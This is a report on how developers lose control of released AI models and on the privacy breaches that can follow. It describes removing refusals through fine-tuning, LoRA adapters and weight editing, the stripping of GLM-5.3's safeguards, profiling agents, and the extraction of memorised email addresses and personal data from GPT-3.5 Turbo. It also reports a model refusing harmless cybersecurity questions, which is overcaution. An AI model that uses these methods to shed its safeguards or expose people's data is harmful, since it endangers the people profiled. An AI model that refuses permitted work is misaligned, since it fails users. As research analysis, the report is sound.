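# Loss of Developer Control over Released AI Models, and the Privacy Breaches That Can Follow

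## What a developer controls before and after release

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that software uses to compute an answer to a user's request. The developer, meaning the organisation that trained the model and first released it, can keep the weights on its own computers and take requests over the internet (a hosted model), or publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model). People who have the weights can run the model without asking anyone, retrain it and share the result. The model may then stop declining requests that its developer trained it to decline, and the developer may never find out.

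Models are trained on text and pictures about real people, and users then give them letters, customer records and photographs. A change to a model's behaviour can breach privacy by exposing any of this material.

Open release still has solid advantages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, notes that researchers who can't afford to train a large model can study and build on a published one, that small language communities can adapt it, and that users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. These benefits arise because people can run and modify their own copies of the model, which is also why the developer loses control of it.

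### Why the weights are enough

A model costs far more to make than to copy. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these two open-weight models has 116.8 billion weights and took 2.1 million hours of specialised processor time to train. The resulting file is about 65 gigabytes, and the model can run on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Most developers of open-weight models hold back their training data and training code, but people can run and alter the models without them.

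The largest models require more expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of the processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own premises at $200,000 or more, though a user can rent the equipment instead. This cost limits who can modify a very large model, but it does much less to limit who can get a modified one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a well-equipped team can remove a model's safeguards (measures in or around the weights meant to prevent harmful behaviour) once and republish the model for ordinary users to download. The framework carries some extra weight on this point because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models itself.

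### Four kinds of access

How much control a developer keeps depends on what it lets out of its hands.

| Kind of access | Watch use? | Filter inputs and outputs? | Repair a fault? | Withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat | Yes | Yes | Yes, for all users at once | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes, including the customer's training data | Yes, and test the changed model before use | Yes | Yes, along with customers' versions |
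| Downloadable weights | No, apart from indirect signs | Only where the person running the model keeps the filters | Only for users who adopt the new version | No, though it can stop offering downloads |
| Leaked or stolen weights | No | No | No | No |

A company that hosts its model can update the filters, cut off an account, monitor patterns of use or shut the system down (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). OpenAI used this control in April 2025, when it returned to the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

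Unintended people can still gain access to a hosted model. In April 2026 Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described a private chat group that had been using Anthropic's restricted Mythos model since the day it was announced, partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group still had access when the story appeared. According to the reports, its members were sending requests to a model on someone else's computers, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the route they used. That would not stop people who had taken a copy of the weights.

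Hosted fine-tuning lets customers change a model without having a copy of it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of sample requests and desired answers, and OpenAI uses the file to update the model's weights. OpenAI then tests the new model in 13 categories of harm, two of which concern sensitive data, and blocks the model if too many answers in a category fail. Microsoft's cloud service screens the file before training and rejects the job if it finds harmful content above a set level. It then evaluates the tuned model before the customer can deploy it.

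These checks can fail. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's safety training through the model's fine-tuning service. It adds that the same removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. The host of a closed model can still shut it down. OpenAI, for example, will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, and every version that customers have fine-tuned from it will stop working on the same day. OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. New customers lost access in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

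Developers have much less control over a model once people can download its weights. OpenAI wrote that attackers could retrain its open models and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access. Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads a month for the larger of these models. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, judge that halting downloads can still slow the spread of a harmful model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls removal from the big hosting sites a significant barrier to casual misuse. Neither measure affects copies that people have already made. A licence may forbid some uses, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, consider such terms hard to enforce. They cite the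 alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

A developer whose weights are leaked or stolen is in the same position, but did not choose it and may not yet have built protections into the weights for that situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. But in 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked beyond the researchers Meta had approved.

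### How people change a model

Fine-tuning is the most common method. The training software shows the model an example, measures how far its answer is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this for the whole set. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training.

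Adapters make fine-tuning cheap. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the kind now in general use, whose name is short for low-rank adaptation. Their method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of extra ones. A count for a single weight matrix shows the saving. A weight matrix is a rectangular table of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. In each layer of gpt-oss-120b, one such table, *W*, takes in a list of 2,880 numbers and gives out a list of 4,096. It therefore holds

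4,096 × 2,880 = 11,796,480 weights.

Full fine-tuning may alter every one of them. An adapter freezes *W* and trains two thin tables instead: *A*, with 8 rows and 2,880 columns, and *B*, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Multiplied together, *B* and *A* give a table of exactly the same shape as *W*, and the changed model uses *W* + *BA* wherever the original used *W*. The new numbers come to

(8 × 2,880) + (4,096 × 8) = 23,040 + 32,768 = 55,808,

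or less than half of one per cent of the original table. The 8 is the adapter's rank, which the person training it picks. A lower rank means fewer numbers and less room for what the adapter can learn.

For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the tables at rank 4. This cut the file stored for each new version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, about the size of several phone photographs. The small file is useless without the base model, but anyone who has the base model can add it in seconds. They can also merge the two by storing *W* + *BA* as the new weights, and subtract *BA* later to get the original back.

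Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports tests of adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models. The adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what their extra numbers could hold. Undoing a habit such as refusal, the trained tendency to decline certain requests, is a small job. Lermen and colleagues, whose work *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises, used an adapter to reverse the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama model for under $200 of computing.

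Some changes need no training. A person with the weights can edit them directly, for instance by calculating which pattern of internal activity accompanies refusals and suppressing it. People often delete some of the weights or round them off merely to save memory, but according to research that Casper and colleagues survey, either change can also impair safety behaviour. They also list merging, which combines two or more models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. The resulting model may have lost a safeguard that one of the original models had.

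The last method uses the files supplied with a model and leaves the weights unchanged. These files include a format that marks who is speaking in a conversation, a standard set of opening instructions (the system prompt), and sometimes separate filters for harmful content. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt first, then instructions from the downstream developer (anyone who adapts another organisation's model for their own purposes), then the user's. On a hosted service, the host controls the top level, but whoever runs a downloaded copy controls all of them. Filters supplied with the weights are an even weaker control, and the UK AI Security Institute describes them as trivial to disable. It still recommends them because they protect against accidents and unskilled misuse, and because other developers can build them into products.

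### Where personal data enters

Personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person, reaches a model by four routes.

The original training data may contain personal information. Large language models learn from trillions of words, many of them from the web, where names, addresses and life stories are common. Training adjusts the model's weights so that likely continuations of a text become more probable. For some passages, particularly ones that occur many times, the adjustment goes so far that the model can reproduce the passage itself. This is called memorisation, and getting the passage back out is called extraction. The developer cannot simply delete the memorised text, because it is not stored as a separate record, and every copy of the weights contains it. The people exposed in this way usually have no relationship with the developer and may not know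 that the model exists.

Fine-tuning can put a second group of people at risk: those whose data is in the downstream developer's own material. OpenAI suggests historical and logged data as good sources of fine-tuning examples, and a firm's logs are often conversations with its customers. The training software may go through the same small file several times. OpenAI warns in its guide that a model can improve at first and then begin to memorise the dataset, so it saves a copy of the model after each of the last three passes. OpenAI mentions no test in its published safety categories for whether the finished model can recite the examples. If it can, the firm's customers are at risk, and the original developer may never have seen their data.

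An assistant can also leak information it handles while it works. OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to search the web, run code and call whatever functions a downstream developer defines. A model that uses tools in this way is called an agent, and its tools may open a mailbox or a patient database. The contents need never enter the weights, but they stay in the model's working text for the length of the task, and the agent may pass them to someone who should not have them. Open weights can protect privacy here, because a user who runs the model locally does not have to send the data to a host. According to OpenAI's guide, one of its hosted interfaces stores model responses for 30 days by default. Solaiman and colleagues list this privacy as a benefit of local hosting and the loss of monitoring as a risk.

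The fourth route is through photographs. Someone can adapt an open image model with pictures of one person until it produces new pictures of that person in scenes that never happened. The likeness is then stored in an adapter small enough to share. Solaiman and colleagues describe apps built on image models that people have used to make intimate images without consent, in some cases by and against minors. Unlike in the other three routes, exposing the person is often the purpose of adapting the model.

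### Willingness and knowledge

Suppose a model's training data included a web page with a woman's private phone number. The model will give the number to a stranger who asks only if it has memorised the number and doesn't refuse the request. Refusal training makes the model unlikely to answer, but it doesn't remove the memorised number. If someone later reverses that training with a few examples or a small adapter, the model will reveal the number without having learned anything new about the woman.

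Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, has had limited success in addressing the first condition. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to obscure hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. In some cases, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back, which could hardly happen if it had been removed. Weakening a model's refusals cannot release knowledge that never entered its weights. Most of this evidence, however, comes from research on dangerous biology, where a developer can filter a whole subject out of the training data. Personal details are scattered across ordinary text and may well be harder to filter.

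The distinction also affects how to interpret an experiment. A model that has become willing to answer but has not memorised the requested information may make up a number or guess an email address from a person's name and employer. A rise in the share of questions a model answers is therefore evidence that it has become more willing to answer. To show that the model revealed memorised data, the experimenter has to check the answers against the true ones and rule out that the model learned them from the fine-tuning examples.

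Removing knowledge from a model's weights does not prevent the model from using information supplied to it later. Casper and colleagues describe a model whose training data held almost nothing on biological threats, but which still answered questions on the subject well when given a textbook or paper containing the answers. Similarly, an assistant reading someone's medical file can repeat what it contains even if the model's weights hold no information about the patient.

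## LLaMA and GLM-5.3, models copied and changed without their developers

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Meta offered the models to universities, public bodies and industry laboratories for non-commercial research. Applicants filled in a form, and Meta decided case by case who could download the weights. On 3 March someone posted on the message board 4chan a link to a copy of the weights. Another person then suggested, on the page where Meta published the models' code, that the company add the link to its download instructions.

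The link led to a torrent, a way of sharing files in which people who download a file can also pass pieces of it to others. No central server holds the file, so no single company can delete it. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies or tools for downloading them, including GitHub, the main site for sharing program code. The requests could make LLaMA harder to find but could not remove copies from private computers.

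Derivatives followed within days. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run LLaMA on a laptop. Three days later a group at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model, fine-tuned on 52,000 sample requests and answers that the group had generated with an OpenAI model. Generating the examples and training the model cost less than $600 in total. The group soon took down Alpaca's public demonstration, citing hosting costs and weak content filters. But the examples and training code stayed public, and other people used them to train adapters on a single home graphics card, with similar results.

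Meta trained LLaMA without teaching it to refuse requests. Some derivatives learned to refuse because their makers trained them on ChatGPT's answers, which included refusals. In May 2023 the programmer Eric Hartford deleted the refusals from one such set of examples, trained a LLaMA model on the rest and published it with an essay defending it. Meta had no say in what the examples contained or in what Hartford removed from them.

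In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta about the leak and named privacy violations and harassment among the misuses they feared. About four-fifths of LLaMA's training text came from general collections of web pages, which inevitably contain personal data, but nobody appears to have linked the leaked copies to the exposure of an identifiable person. In July 2023 Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially, rather than returning to restricted release.

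LLaMA is old and weak by current standards, but its leak still shows the flaw in releasing weights only to approved people. A single recipient can defeat the restriction by passing on the file.

### GLM-5.3 without its refusals

The Chinese company Z.ai deliberately published the weights of GLM-5.3, two weeks after presenting the model on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted to test and strengthen its controls before releasing the weights. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model.

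In a news report on the launch, Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights that people download, and critics in the same report said the safeguards would be harder to enforce after release.

GLM-5.3's weights appeared on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, on 28 August (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). On 31 August, Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, launched a commercial product built on them. The company is named after the trade term for editing refusals out of a model's weights. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company promotes its AI as a system that "doesn't say no" and offers it for attack-style security testing that other models decline.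 Abliteration does set some limits of its own, without Z.ai's involvement. A spokesperson told Wright that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

Vonk (2026), a blogger who usually argues for running models at home, reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that other people published stripped versions within days of the release. One uploader, using the name Audnai, offered a version marketed for offensive hacking.

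A month after the release, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers using simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to Vonk, Anthropic tried three approaches, with 50 runs of each variant. Two left the weights unchanged and succeeded 64% and 92% of the time. The third edited the refusals out of the weights, after which the model complied in all 50 runs. With that many runs, the attack's true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

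Anthropic also gave the edited model a separate set of clearly harmful requests. The edited model refused between 2% and 12% of them, while the original had refused over 90%. Its score on science questions did not fall, which matters for misuse because a model that answers harmful requests is less useful if removing its refusals also damages its general ability.

The editing took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Lermen and colleagues had reversed the safety training of a Llama model for under $200, but GLM-5.3 is far larger. Running it requires at least 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick, which is well beyond an ordinary laptop. Someone without such equipment can pay a company like Abliteration for access to a version with its safeguards already removed.

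Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and the analysis ends, as Vonk points out, by calling on governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. The comparison with Claude is also not entirely equal, because two of the three approaches need a kind of access that Anthropic's hosted service gives to nobody. Claude's better result is therefore partly due to hosting and partly due to stronger refusals.

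Other evidence supports the main finding, however. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had already noted in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that people who host the previous model's open weights themselves can get around its safeguards. The uploader Audnai claims that a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. This claim is an advertisement, but the figure is within the range that Anthropic measured.

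Anthropic and Z.ai disagree about whether GLM-5.3 had real protections. Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released it "without meaningful safeguards", while Z.ai says it spent the two weeks on safety testing and hardening. Vonk thinks both can be true, since Z.ai may have trained refusals that others could then remove. The 64% result counts somewhat against Z.ai, because the attackers in that test hadn't altered the model. Stronger refusals would have made misuse harder for people using the unaltered model, but research from before GLM-5.3 gives reason to doubt that they would have held up against someone editing the weights.

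### Why refusals come off easily

Refusal training comes near the end of a model's training and uses far less data than the rest. It teaches the model to refuse certain requests but leaves most of its abilities intact.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model hosted by OpenAI, on only ten examples designed to undo its safety training. The fine-tuning cost less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though by less.

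In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. A model's internal state at each step of processing a request is a long list of numbers. A "direction" is a fixed pattern of change across that list, in which some numbers rise and others fall in set proportions. In each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, the researchers found one direction that was strongly present when the model was about to refuse.

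The researchers then tested whether this direction caused the refusals or only accompanied them. Suppressing it made the models answer harmful requests they had previously declined, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction therefore largely controls whether the models refuse, and suppressing it had little effect on their other abilities. This is why someone can remove refusals without retraining the model.

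The finding covers chat models current in 2024, and developers have since tried training models to resist such changes. The weakness was still there two years later in at least one leading open model, GLM-5.3. Abliteration told customers that it had found the mechanism behind the model's refusals and removed it without changing anything else. The claim that nothing else changed comes from the seller, but it agrees with Anthropic's unchanged science scores.

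People can now remove a model's refusals without understanding this research. The programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann publishes Heretic, a free tool that does this to the large laboratories' open models.

### Stripped models on Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as "abliterated", uncensored or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Uploaders choose these labels, so the count misses models stripped of their safeguards but not labelled that way. It may also include several versions of the same model, packaged for different machines. It does not show how many people use the models or for what.

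Labels can also be exaggerated, but one researcher tested a sample of the models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) covers 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face and reports how selected modified models responded to unsafe requests, including ones for election disinformation, instructions for crimes and ways to evade regulation. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and modified ones with about 80%. Some smaller modified models complied as often as much larger ones, so a person with modest hardware can run a model that complies with such requests, although it will be less capable than a larger one.

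Models with their refusals in place still answered 19.2% of unsafe requests, and removing the refusals roughly quadrupled that rate. Even then, about a fifth of the requests failed to get a compliant answer.

Hugging Face can remove models from its site, and its content policy prohibits those designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals might help with all of these, but that doesn't mean its maker designed it to. The rule depends on what the model was designed for, and an uploader can remove a model's refusals without stating a purpose.

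In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader, Audnai, had explicitly advertised for offensive hacking. A second stripped version of GLM-5.3 from Audnai stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Models from other people with equally direct descriptions also stayed up, including a GLM-5.3 derivative whose makers say they tested it on generating ransomware and software that records keystrokes. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one model and kept the others. The platform has also faced criticism for hosting sexual deepfake tools.

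Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, sees a difference between a determined criminal who strips a model privately and a platform that offers stripped models to everyone. If he is right, consistent removals would reduce casual misuse, but the October removal is too small a test to show whether they would.

### What a willing model does to privacy

Removing a model's safeguards makes it more likely to reveal personal data it has memorised, though it adds no new data. For most private individuals, a greater danger is probably that the model will comply with requests to find and compile information about them from other sources.

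Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, tested this kind of search by building an agent that starts with a little information about a person, typically a full name and an employer or university, and searches public sources for more. It produced each profile within ten minutes for less than $3. The profiles were over 90% accurate, and the agent outperformed human analysts. At those rates, profiling a thousand people one after another would take at most about a week and $3,000.

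The researchers sort the information such an agent finds by how much work it takes to find. The simplest information is stated outright, like an email address on a university page. Other facts can be inferred from a single text that doesn't state them. In one example, a blogger mentions a "hook turn" on the way to work, a shop's prices and a television series watched after school, and a model can infer that she is in Melbourne and between 45 and 50.

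The most revealing facts have to be pieced together from several sources. Chen and colleagues describe a student who posts a conference acceptance email with the name blacked out and says it is for their first paper. In another post, the student praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city. The city has only one university, and the conference publishes a list of accepted papers with their authors and institutions. An agent can combine these sources to work out the student's name.

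People could always build such profiles by hand, but it took time. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that profiling from messy, unstructured material once required too much expertise to be practical on a large scale, and that language models remove this limit. It also cautions that some studies of automated profiling used clean text or pictures designed to contain sensitive clues, whereas real posts often reveal little. Chen and colleagues report their figures for real-world scenarios, which answers part of that objection. Even at 90% accuracy, up to one fact in ten is wrong, and a wrong address can lead a harasser to someone else's home.

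Chen and colleagues used mainstream models, so their results show what a profiler could do without removing a model's refusals. Earlier work suggests that refusals were already a weak barrier. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues had language models infer details such as location, age and income from real Reddit users' posts. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and the researchers concluded that safety training did not effectively protect the users.

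In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), mainstream models researched 101 volunteers online and wrote emails tailored to them. Of those who received the fully automated emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for generic emails. Although this was a study with volunteers, an impersonator needs the same combination of personal research and tailored deception.

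Removing refusals may therefore add less to ordinary profiling than the jump from 19.2% to about 80% suggests. A search for a professor's career history looks harmless, and most models will carry it out. Removing refusals should matter more when the request makes a harmful purpose plain, for example when someone asks for help finding a former partner who has moved away to escape them. A direct test would give such requests to the same model before and after its refusals are removed, and check the answers for accuracy. No one appears to have published such a test. The unsafe requests described in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* concerned other subjects, so its figures don't measure this effect.

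A person who runs a stripped model also has no host that might notice an account compiling files on hundreds of people. Some of the defences that Chen and colleagues propose need a host as well, because they depend on a model's vendor adding protective instructions or controlling what the model reads. In others, universities and employers publish less linkable information and remove hidden data from files, and individuals add text to their pages that confuses automated readers. These could still help against a stripped model, but they leave the work to the people exposed and to publishers, who, the researchers observe, are often unwilling to delete old pages.

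Released models can also expose information that was never public. Vonk describes a test in which an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In a separate test on known browser flaws, the model built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, or about 12%.

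This demonstration took place in a closed environment and exposed no real person's files. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that by 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert takes this as a reason to doubt the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but the period is short. Investigators also rarely learn which model an attacker ran privately, and they would be even less likely to learn which one a stalker had used to find an address.

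### The case for unrestricted models

Weidmann calls safety training "censorship" and says removing it "turns a model into an answering machine". In this view, the modified model is a neutral tool, and responsibility lies with the person who uses it. Hartford made a similar argument in his 2023 essay. He objected to having software on his own computer that would not answer some of his questions, and he thought a few American companies should not set moral limits for users everywhere.

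Security testers have a more practical complaint, which is that their requests look much like a criminal's, even though they are paid to attack systems with the owner's permission so that the owner can repair the weaknesses. Wright reports that after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it similarly argued that developers of free software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, not only the partners of a few closed companies. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's capabilities can help defenders.

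Some users run models locally for privacy, as Vonk does with dictation. This is a stronger argument for open weights than for removing refusals, because an unmodified model also keeps the recordings on the user's own computer. Privacy is a reason to remove refusals only when the original model refuses legitimate private work, such as a lawyer's questions about the evidence in an abuse case.

One reply is that testers can get what they need through vetted access. Anthropic gave its restricted Mythos model to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and Z.ai ran a smaller programme before it released the weights. Vetting lets the provider check who is asking and withdraw access later. But it also lets the provider decide who counts as a defender, which is what Z.ai objected to, and a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may never be given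 access.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute, called it alarming that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. The US government's voluntary safety checks for new models exempt open ones, and Wright found no federal rule requiring developers to build in particular safeguards. Arditi, whose research helped make the technique possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about it.

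The defence is strongest where the user has permission, as when a company hires a tester, agrees to the attack and gets a report afterwards. People whom a stranger profiles with the same model have not agreed to it, and they will probably not find out which model the stranger used. Neither Z.ai nor the person who removed the model's refusals will know that the profiling happened.

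## GPT-3.5 Turbo and the recovery of email addresses by fine-tuning

In November 2023 White, a New York Times journalist, received an email from a stranger named Rui Zhu, a doctoral student at Indiana University Bloomington. Zhu explained that he had got White's address from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's newest hosted models. White's article, *How Strangers Got My Email Address From ChatGPT’s Model*, reports that Zhu's team had obtained work and personal addresses for more than 30 of the newspaper's employees.

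GPT-3.5 Turbo relied only on its weights, unlike the profiling agents described earlier, which searched the web. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train it on a short list of Times employees' verified names and addresses, then asked it for others. It answered requests that ChatGPT would normally have declined. According to Oman Observer's *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (2024), a reprint of the article, 80% of the work addresses were correct. Many of the personal ones were wrong, some by only a few characters.

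OpenAI said that the safety of fine-tuned models was very important to it, and that it trains its models to reject requests for private information even when the information is on the open web. But fine-tuning had undone that training. "They do not have the protections on the fine-tuned data," Zhu said.

White points out that his address was no secret, but he worried that the same method might reveal something more sensitive. Whether it could depends on how the model produced the addresses. Many employers build staff addresses from names by a fixed rule. A model that picks up the rule from a few examples can produce a colleague's address without having seen it in training, but the rule doesn't help with personal addresses, which people choose for themselves. The gap between the two kinds of address is therefore what one would expect if the model was largely guessing. The gap is also consistent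 with memorisation, because work addresses appear more often on public web pages, so the model may have seen them many times in training.

### Janus

*The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, including Zhu, 2023) describes a method called Janus. (This is a different Chen from the one who led *Profiling for Pennies*.) The method builds on catastrophic forgetting, a known weakness of neural networks in which training on new material changes the weights that handled older material and so worsens performance on it. Earlier research had found that retraining on a small sample of the old material can quickly restore much of that performance. The team wanted to know whether training on a few known pairs of names and email addresses would likewise make a model give correct addresses for other people.

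OpenAI does not publish GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data, so the researchers first tried the process on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with public weights. They trained it on emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A US regulator had published about 500,000 messages from Enron employees. The researchers then trained the model on Wikipedia articles until it gave almost no correct addresses. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 30 of the original pairs of names and addresses and tested it only on the remaining ones.

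The largest GPT-2 model gave the correct address for 0.11% of 10,097 targets before this last step and for 35.19% afterwards. Very few examples produced most of the effect. On a slightly smaller GPT-2, one pair recovered 15.47% of the addresses and ten pairs recovered 30.61%.

To find out what had survived the Wikipedia training, Chen and colleagues examined the smallest GPT-2, which processes text in 12 successive layers. They compared its internal activity after it had learned the addresses, after the Wikipedia training, and after the recovery. They scored how similarly two versions of the model represented the same inputs, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). After the Wikipedia training, most layers still represented the name–address pairs much as before, and the main change was in the last layer. Fine-tuning on 0.1% of the pairs largely restored that layer, even for pairs outside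 the fine-tuning set.

This is weaker evidence of memorisation than it may seem. The measure compares how a model handles a whole set of names and addresses, so it could reflect a general skill at turning names into Enron addresses rather than memory of individual addresses. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison in which the researchers fine-tuned the model on pairs from its training data, on real pairs it had never seen, and on random strings. The pairs from the training data restored its internal activity best. If only the company's naming rule mattered, unseen Enron addresses should have worked equally well, because they follow it too. However, the comparison measured internal similarity and did not count correct addresses.

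The counts themselves suggest a good deal of guessing. Many Enron addresses have a form like john.smith@enron.com, and the researchers acknowledge that this may inflate their results. When they repeated the test on 3,283 addresses at other domains, the success rate on the largest model fell to 3.71%, compared with 0.19% before fine-tuning. Assuming the two tests are comparable, a rough calculation gives the rate for the company's own addresses:

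(35.19% of 10,097) − (3.71% of 3,283) ≈ 3,553 − 122 = 3,431 correct,

out of 10,097 − 3,283 = 6,814 addresses, or about half. The model did more than ten times better on addresses that follow a company rule. The examples also steered its answers. When every example was a Yahoo address, nearly 90% of the addresses it produced were Yahoo addresses too.

Other data was harder to guess. In one test, the largest model had to match usernames with US social security numbers. Its success rate rose from 0.06% to 2.08% of 1,618 targets, or from about one correct number to about 34. Nobody can work out a social security number from a username, so those numbers must have come from the training data. The model still failed on most targets, but the numbers it recovered matter more to the people concerned than a work email address would.

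### From GPT-2 to a commercial model

The team then tested GPT-3.5 Turbo. Earlier research suggested that its training data included the Enron emails. After fine-tuning the model on ten pairs, the team recovered 699 of 1,000 target addresses (69.9%). With 100 pairs, the rate was slightly lower, at 65.8%.

Without fine-tuning, prompts designed to get around the model's refusals made it produce an address for 83.4% of requests, but none was correct. Adding sample pairs to the prompt raised that share to 99.2%, but the model was still making up every address. It gave correct addresses only after fine-tuning, which could have restored its memory of them or improved its grasp of Enron's naming rule.

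The same method failed on Enron addresses with Llama 2, which the researchers fine-tuned through Microsoft's cloud service for less than $20. After training on 100 pairs, the model produced an address 98.2% of the time, but never the correct one. Meta had said it removed data from some sites with a lot of personal information, and Chen and colleagues think it probably left out the Enron emails. If they are right, Llama 2 is an accidental control, a model that had not seen the addresses and could not produce them even with plenty of examples of the pattern. But Llama 2 is smaller than GPT-3.5 Turbo and differs from it in many other ways, and it is odd that it never guessed even one address that followed the pattern. The study had no version of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained without the Enron emails, so it can't show how many of the 699 addresses the model had memorised.

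OpenAI acknowledged the findings after the researchers reported them. Neither OpenAI's service nor Microsoft's had blocked the training.

### Passages too long to guess

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) provides stronger evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo had memorised personal data. When asked to repeat a single word indefinitely, ChatGPT eventually stopped repeating it and produced unrelated text, some of it word for word from its training data. The researchers spent $200 to collect more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, and confirmed each by finding it in a nine-terabyte collection of web text. They also checked 15,000 outputs and found that 16.9% contained memorised personal data, such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays.

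These matches are too long and specific to be coincidences. A passage counted as memorised only if it matched at least 50 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), or roughly 38 words. The outputs also included an exact bitcoin address and web links containing random characters, which follow no rule that a model could have learned.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), an expanded version of the study, Nasr, Rando and colleagues added fine-tuning. They used OpenAI's service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to continue a text instead of replying to it, using 1,000 passages they had already extracted. The share of its outputs containing memorised text, excluding text from the fine-tuning examples, rose from 0.29% to 23.73%. The training cost $3. The same fine-tuning raised GPT-4's share from 0.97% to 20.46% and cost $30.

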